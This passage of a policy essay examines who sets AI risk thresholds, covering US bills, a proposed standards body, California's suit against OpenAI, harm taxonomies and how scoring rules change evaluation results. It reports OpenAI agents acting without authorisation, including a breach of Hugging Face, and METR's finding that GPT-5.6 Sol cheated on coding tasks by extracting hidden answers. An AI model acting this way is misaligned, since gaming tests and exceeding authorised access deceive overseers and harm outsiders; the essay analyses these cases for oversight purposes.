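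Lehane describes two Californian bills on AI assessors. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set registration, independence, transparency and accountability requirements for AI auditors. Both had passed the legislature by 9 September 2026 and were on their way to Governor Gavin Newsom. They cover some of the same ground as AEF-1, a standard that evaluators wrote for themselves. As Lehane describes them, neither bill sets a level of acceptable risk, although a designated assessor with a broad enough remit might end up judging what level is acceptable.

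### The FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the most ambitious American proposal, would have someone other than the developer judge whether the developer's framework is good enough. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It uses the three elements of the state laws (a harm definition, a developer's framework and an audit) and adds a licensed verifier.

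The federal bill's harm definition uses the same figures as California's SB 53 but differs in two ways. SB 53 covers "expert-level" assistance with a weapon, while the federal bill covers any assistance "that is not publicly available", which is an easier condition to meet. The federal bill also adds cyber weapons to the list.

Larger developers have more duties. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report when it releases one. A large developer, with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years, must also publish a framework containing the risk thresholds it uses. Every year, it must hire a third party to check whether it has "substantially complied". If it rewrites the framework, it must publish a justification within 30 days after the change, but it doesn't need anyone's approval.

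Two provisions could let someone other than the developer set the definition. The first requires a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. These must address how developers identify their thresholds, so the official might be able to set a common minimum. But the bill does not require this, and a rule that only required every framework to contain thresholds might also satisfy it.

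The other applies to very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Each would have to retain an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess whether its framework and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". An ordinary compliance audit does not judge adequacy in this way. The verifier would have access to unredacted material, cover models that the company uses only internally, and report at least every six months.

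The bill defines mitigation as "acceptable" if it is good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an incident that kills 20,000 people. Its expected toll is 20 lives a year, so if its medical uses would save 100 lives a year, it passes on a simple reading of the definition. A regulator who tolerated at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of such an incident would reject it. By passing the bill, Congress would choose the more permissive of these two approaches whenever the benefits are large.

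The comparison also adds up benefits and harms regardless of whom they affect, so a model could pass even if it enriched its developer and customers while endangering everyone else. This makes the bill a weaker answer to the argument that the people who bear the risk should decide about it.

Much would depend on the verifiers' judgement. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe with much precision, and a verifier who put it at 1 in 100,000 in this example would reach an expected toll of one death every five years. Applicants for a licence must propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate. Two licensed verifiers could therefore apply different tests to the same model, and the developer chooses which of them to hire. As a safeguard against leniency, the bill provides that a verifier loses its licence if the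 models it verified fail to reach acceptable levels, unless it had identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out.

Government officials would apply the harm definition directly in an emergency. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. Of all the instruments here, this power comes closest to letting a public body decide that a particular model is too dangerous, although it could be used only once the danger was present or impending.

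The bill would also stop states from placing new requirements on frontier developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing or incident reporting. The sponsors aimed this at SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. A weak federal definition would therefore be worse than a weak definition that left states free to act, because states could not go beyond it.

The FRONTIER Act's prospects were uncertain at the start of December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought the wider package might get a floor vote in December. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. Keith (2026) reports in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* that Democrat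 Frank Pallone is in line to chair the committee from January. Bills that Congress has not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI, but that nobody yet knows what form the effort will take.

OpenAI's support is partial. A spokesperson told CBS News that the company backs the independent assessments but has not endorsed the whole bill.

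### Hassabis's standards body and the White House Accord

A standards body could set thresholds without waiting for Congress to write them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body in July 2026. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under federal oversight.

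Hassabis would have this body develop the assessment protocols and work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on tests relevant to national security. Developers would share new models with it 30 days before release. The arrangement would be voluntary at first. Once the protocol had proved effective, developers could deploy a model in the United States only if it passed.

Hindustan Times' *Future is not yet written* quotes a passage that classes a model as "Frontier-class" if it reaches certain scores on benchmarks that the standards body picks and regularly updates. The body would decide which models to examine and, through its protocol, which ones pass. That would give it much more control over definitions than the state laws give any public authority. An outside evaluator working under the protocol would apply the body's threshold instead of the developer's.

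The plan's weak point is how the body would decide what counts as a pass. Benchmarks can show that one model is more capable than another, but not how much capability is too much. The body would have to judge separately how much risk is acceptable, and Hassabis's emphasis on keeping the body "technically focused" may obscure that judgment. A board of technical experts has no obvious mandate to make it for the public unless Congress or a federal agency gives it one.

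The White House Accord does less. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and that it covers internal controls and outside auditors. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) calls the agreement nonbinding. An auditor hired by a company under the Accord would need a standard to audit against, and neither account suggests that the signatories agreed on common thresholds. The most likely standard is the company's own framework, which would make the Accord a voluntary version of the third design.

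| Instrument | What it fixes | Who sets the capability threshold | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Severity of harm; duty to follow a framework | Developer | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53, after amendment | Developer | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits | Developer | Audits from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Four risk domains; quality of tests | Developer | Applies to signatories |
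| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Who may assess or audit | Not addressed in Lehane's summary | Passed by the legislature, September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Severity of harm; cost-benefit test of safeguards | Developer, subject to federal minimums and a verifier's judgment | Introduced; in committee in September |
| Hassabis's proposal | Benchmarks and assessment protocol | Standards body | Proposal |
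| White House Accord | Internal controls and outside auditors | Probably the developer | Signed; nonbinding |

### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can also act against a developer without using any definition of AI risk. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, which he called "entirely foreseeable". The suit also covers other incidents in which OpenAI's agents acted without authorisation.

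California's suit against OpenAI appears to rest on neither SB 53's definition nor the company's Preparedness Framework, since press accounts of the complaint mention neither as its basis. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. Both bodies of law apply to businesses in general.

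Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the reports of the Hugging Face breach mention neither. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition, so any loss of control would count and the developer would have 72 hours to report it. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control". Bonta's complaint cites more than 80 losses of control over agents during testing, a count that his office got from OpenAI itself. A company with a narrower definition of losing control could have reported far fewer incidents from the same records.

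OpenAI's own words do matter to the first claim. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. To prove that, the state has to compare what OpenAI told the public with what it did. A company that had promised less would have been harder to accuse, and a law that enforces developers' frameworks has the same drawback.

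In its nuisance claim, IBTimes UK reports, California contends that the harm unsafe testing does to outsiders, including companies and public bodies, could outweigh its value to society. A judge who accepted this would decide what level of risk was unreasonable without assuming that OpenAI's threshold was right. But the ruling would come after the event and apply to one company, so other developers would learn only roughly where the limit was.

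The remedies suggest that the state wants changes in conduct more than fines. It is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The court might count violations differently, but if it treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. An injunction, or an order to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, could cost far more. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

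If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, such suits would probably still be possible, because the bill preserves generally applicable state laws.

### What the AI institutes agreed in July 2026

The international network of government AI institutes has so far agreed only on methods, not on a common definition. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first best-practice document to coincide with a meeting in Seoul. The members had earlier dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the network's name and refocused its work on the science of measurement.

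The document advises outside evaluators on automated tests, in which software grades the answers, usually with another language model. Before running a test, evaluators should decide why they are testing, define precisely what they want to measure, and explain why the chosen benchmark measures it. They should then use separate questions for adjusting prompts and for the final score. Otherwise an evaluator could tune the prompts until the model did unusually well on those questions and mistake the result for general ability. As a starting point, the document suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustment and 20–30% for the final score.

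Some of the document's advice concerns how definitions affect results. It warns that counting any success in several attempts measures something different from averaging the results, and recommends that evaluators choose the rule that fits what they mean to measure, such as worst-case statistics for risk assessment. It also notes that automation can lead evaluators to measure what software can easily score instead of the ability that concerns them.

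None of this sets a level of danger. The document does not cover the interpretation of results, tests of safeguards, tests of agents, or studies of uplift. Excluding uplift matters because OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on it. An evaluator could follow every recommendation, report a model's score on virology questions with a proper margin of error, and still have no guidance on whether the model is too dangerous to release.

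The institutes may have been wise to start here. Governments that disagree about acceptable risk can still agree on how to avoid a misleading score, and comparable scores would make thresholds easier to debate later. The network plans further guidance, especially on agents.

### Objections and replies

Legislation is slow. Obernolte released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026 and split it into 11 bills to suit the House's committees. By mid-September none had reached the floor. He called it "a frustratingly slow process". If the FRONTIER Act were enacted, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If officials took the full 180 days and issued a suitable licence that same day, a developer could wait about 18 months. By comparison, Anthropic published four revisions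 of its policy in less than five months of 2026.

Supporters reply that a law can set a fixed standard and let others update the tests. Fathom, the nonprofit that Andrew Freedman heads, praises the FRONTIER Act for setting one public standard and licensing competing verifiers, who can keep improving their methods. Freedman thinks that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". This is a good reply when a benchmark or scoring rule is outdated, but a weaker one when the definition is, because a standard as broad as "benefits outweigh risks" stays current mainly by leaving the hard decisions to whoever applies it.

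The bill lets the Under Secretary raise, but not lower, the computing threshold that determines which models the law covers. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

Another common objection is that governments lack expertise and developers can outbid them for researchers. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI are partial counterexamples, since OpenAI credits both with improving its systems. The FRONTIER Act would add expert panels and let verifiers subcontract specialised work. Hassabis expects industry money to pay for skilled staff and large-scale computing. But expertise and independence are hard to combine in a field with only a few dozen organisations. The bill requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and many of the people who know how to test a frontier model have worked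 for or with a developer. Congress's audit office would report each year on whether the verifiers had stayed independent.

Some critics worry more that officials have too much discretion than that they are too weak. ITPro reports that the White House temporarily banned exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over security concerns. Without a statutory definition, a company facing such an order has little basis for judging whether it is justified. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by making its emergency powers the only way for any federal official to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk, and by allowing the developer to challenge an order in court.

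Industry influence is the most serious problem for this view, since a public definition that developers largely wrote would have the authority of law without being independent of the industry. Hassabis's proposed body would depend on the industry for money. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* suggests that his exemption for start-ups and academic research sidesteps the charge of regulatory capture, in which established companies use rules to hold back smaller rivals. The exemption does help with that, but it doesn't address another kind of capture, in which regulated companies persuade the regulator to set requirements they can already meet. His proposal to put independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board is a better safeguard against that, depending on who appoints them.

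Companies can also gain influence through the text of a law. The FRONTIER Act would require each developer to explain in its framework how it incorporates widely accepted national, international and industry practices. Most existing practice on capability thresholds comes from the developers' own frameworks, so companies could satisfy this requirement largely by citing one another. Lehane says openly that OpenAI is writing its own system for reporting misalignment incidents and hopes it will inform federal requirements.

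Defenders of public definitions can reply that developers already fully control most thresholds, so even a process captured by industry might leave them with less control. Federal rules under the bill would go through public notice and comment, where a biosecurity researcher or a state attorney general could object to a threshold before it took effect. Anthropic and OpenAI can publish a new framework without giving anyone that chance.

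## The objection that the shared list leaves out or plays down harms

A law that adopted the developers' categories would also miss the harms those categories leave out. Some critics object that AI developers have changed what engineers mean by safety, so even a careful test against a developer's threshold proves little about whether a system is safe. Others object that the usual list of dangers is too short, and that evaluators neglect harms missing from it.

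### How engineers use the word "safety"

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers have taken over the vocabulary of safety engineering without its methods. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the power of technology companies. They are mainly concerned with military systems and other uses where a failure can kill, but they expect low standards there to spread to civilian fields such as policing and energy.

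Their model is the nuclear industry. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power, was a pioneer of formal risk analysis. In that tradition, a risk tolerance is the amount of risk that a society or a person will accept, and a risk threshold is the level of exposure above which somebody has to act. Society sets the tolerance first, and the threshold is based on it. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should only estimate the risks, and elected representatives and regulators should decide which ones to accept.

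Once there is a threshold, the developer writes a safety case to show that the system stays within it in a particular use and setting. The threshold is often a number, as in Khlaaf and Myers West's example of Safety Integrity Levels, which grade how reliably a protective function must work. At level 1 the function may fail on 1–10% of the occasions that call for it, and at level 4 on only 0.001–0.01%. An evaluator can test a system against figures like these. If the trials are independent and resemble real use, about 300 without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the upper limit for level 2, and about 30,000 would be needed for level 4.

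Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI developers have replaced this with general assessments of a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals people intend. They call the change "safety revisionism". In the Google DeepMind framework they discuss, a safety case helps set the target for a model's robustness. Engineers set the target first, then use the safety case to show that the system meets it. A company that uses the safety case for both purposes has no independent standard for judging the model.

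Critics also object when developers claim, for example, that a model will not autonomously try to undermine their safety measures. Developers attach no number to these claims and don't define "undermine" or "autonomously". "Red-teaming" has also changed meaning. In cybersecurity it is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one, but in AI it usually means trying to make a model produce harmful output.

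The main consequence for evaluators is that they cannot establish that a model is safe in general. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, and nobody certifies vehicles in general. By the same reasoning, a good score on a general benchmark doesn't show that a model is fit to help choose military targets. Khlaaf and Myers West cite the Israeli military's use of general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, despite evidence that such models perform poorly in Arabic.

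On this argument, an evaluator should ask where people will use the system, how it could fail there, and which public body accepted that level of risk. If none has, the evaluator can still report what the model did but should not call the result evidence of safety. The four claims that Apollo Research is testing at OpenAI would not meet this standard because they contain no failure rates and no public body agreed to them. Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar complaint about governments, and say the UK AI Security Institute has also adopted capability evaluation in place of established methods.

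The argument is strongest on who should decide how much harm is tolerable. OpenAI decided for itself that severe harm begins at thousands of deaths, and a better test of its models would not make that decision more democratic. Khlaaf and Myers West want governments to convene civil society, legislatures and judicial bodies to settle how many deaths people will accept, and in which settings. They admit that this can take years or decades. The history they recount also suggests that the division of labour can be less strict than they recommend, since Starr, an engineer, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people.

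They are less convincing when they dismiss dangerous autonomous capabilities as speculative, because OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face. Testing each application separately would also miss some of the dangers that the developers' frameworks cover, such as someone using a chatbot to plan a biological attack. Nobody would submit that use for certification. Failure rates are a poor guide to these dangers, because an attacker looks for the one request in 10,000 that works and then repeats it.

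### Deaths that come one at a time

Starr's work also helps explain how a definition can play down a harm without excluding it by name. Khlaaf and Myers West distinguish societal risk, the probability of an event that kills many people, from individual risk, the probability that a given person dies in a year. They say democracies use a mix of the two to set safety thresholds. Developers' definitions of severe harm are mostly about societal risk.

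Suppose a chatbot with 100 million users raises each user's chance of dying in a given year by one in a million. It would cause about 100 deaths a year. That is well below OpenAI's threshold of thousands, and if the deaths happened separately, they would also fall outside California's definition, which requires a single incident. The added risk would be a hundredth of Starr's limit for nuclear power, so a regulator who looked at individual risk might still accept the product. But that regulator would at least have to consider the deaths, while an evaluator working only from the usual capability thresholds would have no reason to look for them.

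### The broader taxonomies

Two broader lists show what the developers' frameworks leave out. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) combines risks from existing taxonomies into a single scheme. The team is based at MIT FutureTech, a research group, and includes members from the University of Queensland, the Future of Life Institute and elsewhere. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, wrote the other list for *AILuminate* (2025), which tests how general-purpose chatbots respond to prompts designed to draw out dangerous, illegal or undesirable answers.

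| List | Author | What it sorts | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework (2025) | OpenAI | Capabilities that could lead to severe harm | 3 |
| Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Anthropic | Capabilities and situations that could lead to catastrophe | 4 thresholds |
| *AILuminate*, version 1.0 | MLCommons | Hazards in a chatbot's text | 12, in 3 groups |
| AI Risk Repository (March 2026) | Slattery and colleagues | Risks named in earlier taxonomies | 24, in 7 domains |

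The numbers are not directly comparable because the lists classify different things. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) distinguishes hazards, which are interactions with a model that create a risk, from harms, which are the resulting bad effects. If a chatbot advises someone to stop taking a medicine and they become ill, the advice is the hazard and the illness is the harm. The developers' thresholds apply at a stage before either, because they concern a model's capabilities, which may never be used.

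Even so, OpenAI's three categories and Anthropic's four fit into three of the repository's 24 subdomains: cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; AI systems with dangerous capabilities, including the ability to develop AI; and AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. The other 21 include unfair discrimination, overreliance on AI, worse jobs, and the welfare of AI systems themselves. Some companies cover more. NVIDIA, for example, lists unlawful discrimination, and signatories of the EU's code must also assess harmful manipulation.

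The repository has a subdomain for environmental harm, such as data centres' energy use, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sets a threshold for it. *AILuminate* could not measure this harm because it grades the text of a chatbot's answers, and a harmless answer may use as much electricity as a harmful one. Both companies' frameworks treat a faster pace of AI research as a danger, but a test of chatbot answers is a poor way to detect it.

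Short lists are common outside the industry too. The taxonomies that Slattery and colleagues reviewed covered an average of eight of the 24 subdomains, with a range of one to 20. Only 3% mentioned AI welfare, and 7% mentioned risks from several AI systems interacting. Their repository is therefore a better record of what authors have written about than of what is dangerous. It also leaves out non-English documents and taxonomies limited to one sector or one kind of risk.

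The number of missing subdomains also does not measure how much danger a framework ignores. Each subdomain counts once, whether it includes plagiarism or weapons of mass destruction, and Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk was.

A common list would still help evaluators describe their work. Slattery and colleagues note that "privacy" can mean that a model doesn't leak personal details from its training data, or that people are free from government surveillance. Two evaluators could both report testing a model for privacy risks even though their tests had nothing in common.

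### Which harms outsiders examine

A list of harms shapes evaluation most clearly when someone builds a test from it. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* describes several benchmarks whose designers first defined their categories and then found or wrote prompts to match, so a harm without a category got no prompts. MLCommons partly reversed this order. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) explains that MLCommons staff and partners wrote a new taxonomy over ten weeks because existing ones did not suit the benchmark, and that they refined the definitions by writing and reviewing prompts. Evaluators can go further and let red teamers create the categories from what they find.

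*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) has the best available count of which harms get attention. The researchers examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored how much detail each gave on seven subjects, from 0 (none) to 3 (enough to understand the evaluation properly). The subjects were bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

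Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average and outsiders' evaluations 2.64. The gap probably exaggerates the difference in effort. Reuel and colleagues found the outside work by searching for each subject, so those papers were in the sample because they covered it, while a developer's report counted even if it did not mention the subject. The scores also measure how fully somebody reported an evaluation, so a bad test can score well if the report is detailed.

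Changes in developers' own reports are more informative. Reporting on environmental costs scored an average of 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for those released three years later. Companies evidently know how to report them, so difficulty alone cannot explain the fall. Reporting on bias was also weaker in most of 2024 and 2025 than in 2022, though it recovered somewhat in the last quarter of the study. One interviewee from a commercial developer said of bias that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". The interviewee also said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

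Outsiders can fill only some of these gaps. Anyone with access to a model can test it for bias, but only the developer knows how much computing power it used or how many people labelled its data. Just 8% of developers' reports covered the working conditions of labellers and moderators, and outsiders published almost nothing on the subject. Reuel and colleagues recommend rules that make developers disclose such information, along with steady funding for outside research.

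Reuel and colleagues also looked at reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, but excluded them because they dealt with other subjects, such as biosecurity. This suggests a division of labour in which evaluators who work closely with developers mostly study severe risks, while academics and nonprofits study bias and harmful content, often with only public access. Evaluators' interests shaped the list alongside developers' frameworks, since METR chose to study autonomous replication before any developer had a threshold for it. But a framework gives a company a reason to invite in evaluators who study the risks it covers, and none of OpenAI's or Anthropic's thresholds requires a specialist in labour conditions.

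### A mental-health evaluation

An evaluator can study harms outside the severe-risk list and still get help from developers. On 31 August 2026, Transluce published an evaluation of how AI models respond to people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI's and Anthropic's capability thresholds cover none of these, although both companies train their models to handle such conversations.

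Transluce wrote profiles of 157 simulated users, many deliberately difficult, and had software play them in more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of models from eight developers. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours. Transluce defined these behaviours with more than 30 clinical experts, so this part of the definition came from neither the developers nor AI safety researchers. Clinicians already understood how half of the behaviours affect people in crisis, while the other half were less clear-cut and emerged during the work.

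The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2–36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. These figures do not estimate how often real users get such answers, because so many of the profiles were hard cases. Transluce had to test the older models through the developer interface because the consumer apps no longer offered them.

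The remaining problems mostly arose when a model treated a crisis as a practical task. Most models would still help write fiction about suicide even when details suggested that the user might be describing their own. Recent models rarely gave practical help with preparing for death, and when they did, it was usually something like help with farewell notes to loved ones. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that a model might recommend support and supply the harmful material in the same answer. An evaluator who checked only whether the model had mentioned a helpline would have passed that answer.

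The developers' cooperation improved the test. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information on how people discuss mental health with their chatbots, which made the simulated users more realistic. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also let Transluce compare their consumer apps with the developer interfaces that most evaluators use. Transluce published the transcripts, the scoring rules and a template of its legal agreements with the three companies.

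Clinicians helped define what counts as reinforcing a delusion, but Transluce's announcement sets no threshold for action, such as a rate at which a company should withdraw a model. In the statements that Axios quotes, OpenAI called the findings "encouraging progress", Anthropic said such reports show where its safeguards can improve, and Google said that Gemini continues to improve, but none of them promised a specific change. Lawsuits may put pressure on the companies. Families have sued OpenAI, Google and others over suicides that followed conversations with chatbots, and Florida has separately sued OpenAI.

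Other evaluators are moving into the same area. Mock and Parham (2026) announced in *Child AI Safety* that the evaluation company Vals would develop tests of AI safety for children and teenagers. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes an audit of 810 simulated conversations in which the risk tended to build over many exchanges, so a reviewer who graded single answers would have missed much of it. According to Axios, Transluce may later adapt its method to harmful manipulation and political persuasion, which would add outside testing of a risk that OpenAI's framework no longer tracks.

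### Replies from defenders of the short list

Defenders of the short list can say that severe risks need concentrated effort. The Frontier Model Forum favours frameworks for harms that could be large, sudden or irreversible. Courts and regulators can respond to a pattern of individual injuries, and companies can correct a product, as the improvement since GPT-4o suggests, but an epidemic cannot be prevented once it has started. This is a good reason for a framework that can halt a release to focus on a few dangers. It does little to justify neglecting other harms, because people were harmed before the chatbots improved, and a specialist in psychosis would probably not otherwise have been testing for bioweapons.

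The reply doesn't address the complaint about who decides how much risk is acceptable. If a danger could kill millions, the public has more reason to want a say in that decision.

Another defence of the short list is that evaluators can test it properly. That is a reason to keep each test narrow, but a field can have many narrow tests on many subjects. Mental health already has several. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) introduced a clinically validated evaluation of chatbot safety in mental health support, and Transluce measured 14 behaviours across 77 model versions. Being on the short list has not made a harm easier to measure, since OpenAI's High threshold for biology still depends on the undefined word "meaningful".

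The reply that broader taxonomies lack thresholds is correct about the repository, which doesn't record likelihood or severity. A company could use its 24 subdomains as a checklist, write a paragraph on each, and never get a result that would stop a release. This criticism applies less to *AILuminate* because it includes a test, though someone still has to decide what score is good enough.

It may be hard to agree on thresholds for the missing harms. *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (Myers) reports that researchers want evaluators to preserve disagreements among experts, instead of averaging them out, and treat them as a warning that a case needs human attention. A single pass mark would hide those disagreements. Still, experts could agree on the worst behaviour, such as encouraging suicide, and leave the rest to judgement.

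This last reply fails against Khlaaf and Myers West, who object that the developers' frameworks also lack properly justified thresholds. A better reply is that waiting decades for a public decision would leave models untested. Evaluators can use a developer's threshold as a temporary measure, provided they say who chose it and don't present a pass as proof that the public has accepted the risk.

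## How the choice of definition changes an evaluation's result

Three evaluations published in 2026 show how much a result can depend on the definition used. One measured the length of task a model can complete, another tested how much AI helps laboratory novices, and the third assessed a model against a threshold for novel weapons. In each case, two readers could accept all the evaluators' observations and still disagree about the result if they used different definitions.

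Whether to count a solution the model copied is a question of definition. More data can't settle it, because the answer depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Better data could settle a disagreement about measurement, such as whether a model solves 30% or 60% of a set of problems.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, then calculated its horizon at a 50% success rate. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

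METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
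|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

How an evaluator scores cheating can greatly change the result. Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task ten times. It succeeds three times without cheating, fails three times without cheating, and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The task is therefore beyond the model's 50% horizon, exactly at it, or within it, respectively.

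Counting cheating as failure measures how often a model completes the task it was given. This is useful to an employer deciding whether to rely on the model, but it may underestimate the model's ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model can get a passing score by any means. That overstates its ability to do real projects, which seldom come with a hidden answer to copy. Discarding the runs in which the model cheated makes sense only if it would have done about as well in them as in its honest attempts, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on tasks it finds hard.

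METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its standard method depends on catching the cheating, because any cheating run it misses counts as a success. METR also believes that the prompts and exact task wording affect how often a model cheats, so slightly different instructions might have produced a different horizon. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of 40-hour weeks. The figure of over 270 hours is far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

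A confidence interval does not reflect how much a result depends on the scoring rule. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40" would have no reason to suspect that another rule gives a result more than 20 times as high. If a developer had set a threshold at 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below it if cheating counted as failure and far above it if cheating counted as success. If the cheating runs were discarded, the evidence would not show whether the model was above or below the threshold.

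METR writes that the measurement depends heavily on its "detection and treatment" of cheating. Better monitoring would help with detection, but even an evaluator with a perfect record of every run would have to choose how to treat cheating, which is a matter of definition.

METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which suggested that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. It did not rely on any of the three estimates, and OpenAI's thresholds are not expressed in hours. This approach is reasonable, but OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores, so METR's own test contributed less to the verdict than a reader might assume.

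Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in METR's November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### What counts as helping a novice

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks, using a harmless virus and receiving no technical instruction. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know who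 had used AI.

The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order.

Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. Under the model, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

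Whether the trial found uplift depends on what the word means.

| Possible meaning of "uplift" | Relevant result from Hong and colleagues | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI at least triples a novice's chance of completing the core tasks | 0.79 times as likely (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) | Evidence against uplift |
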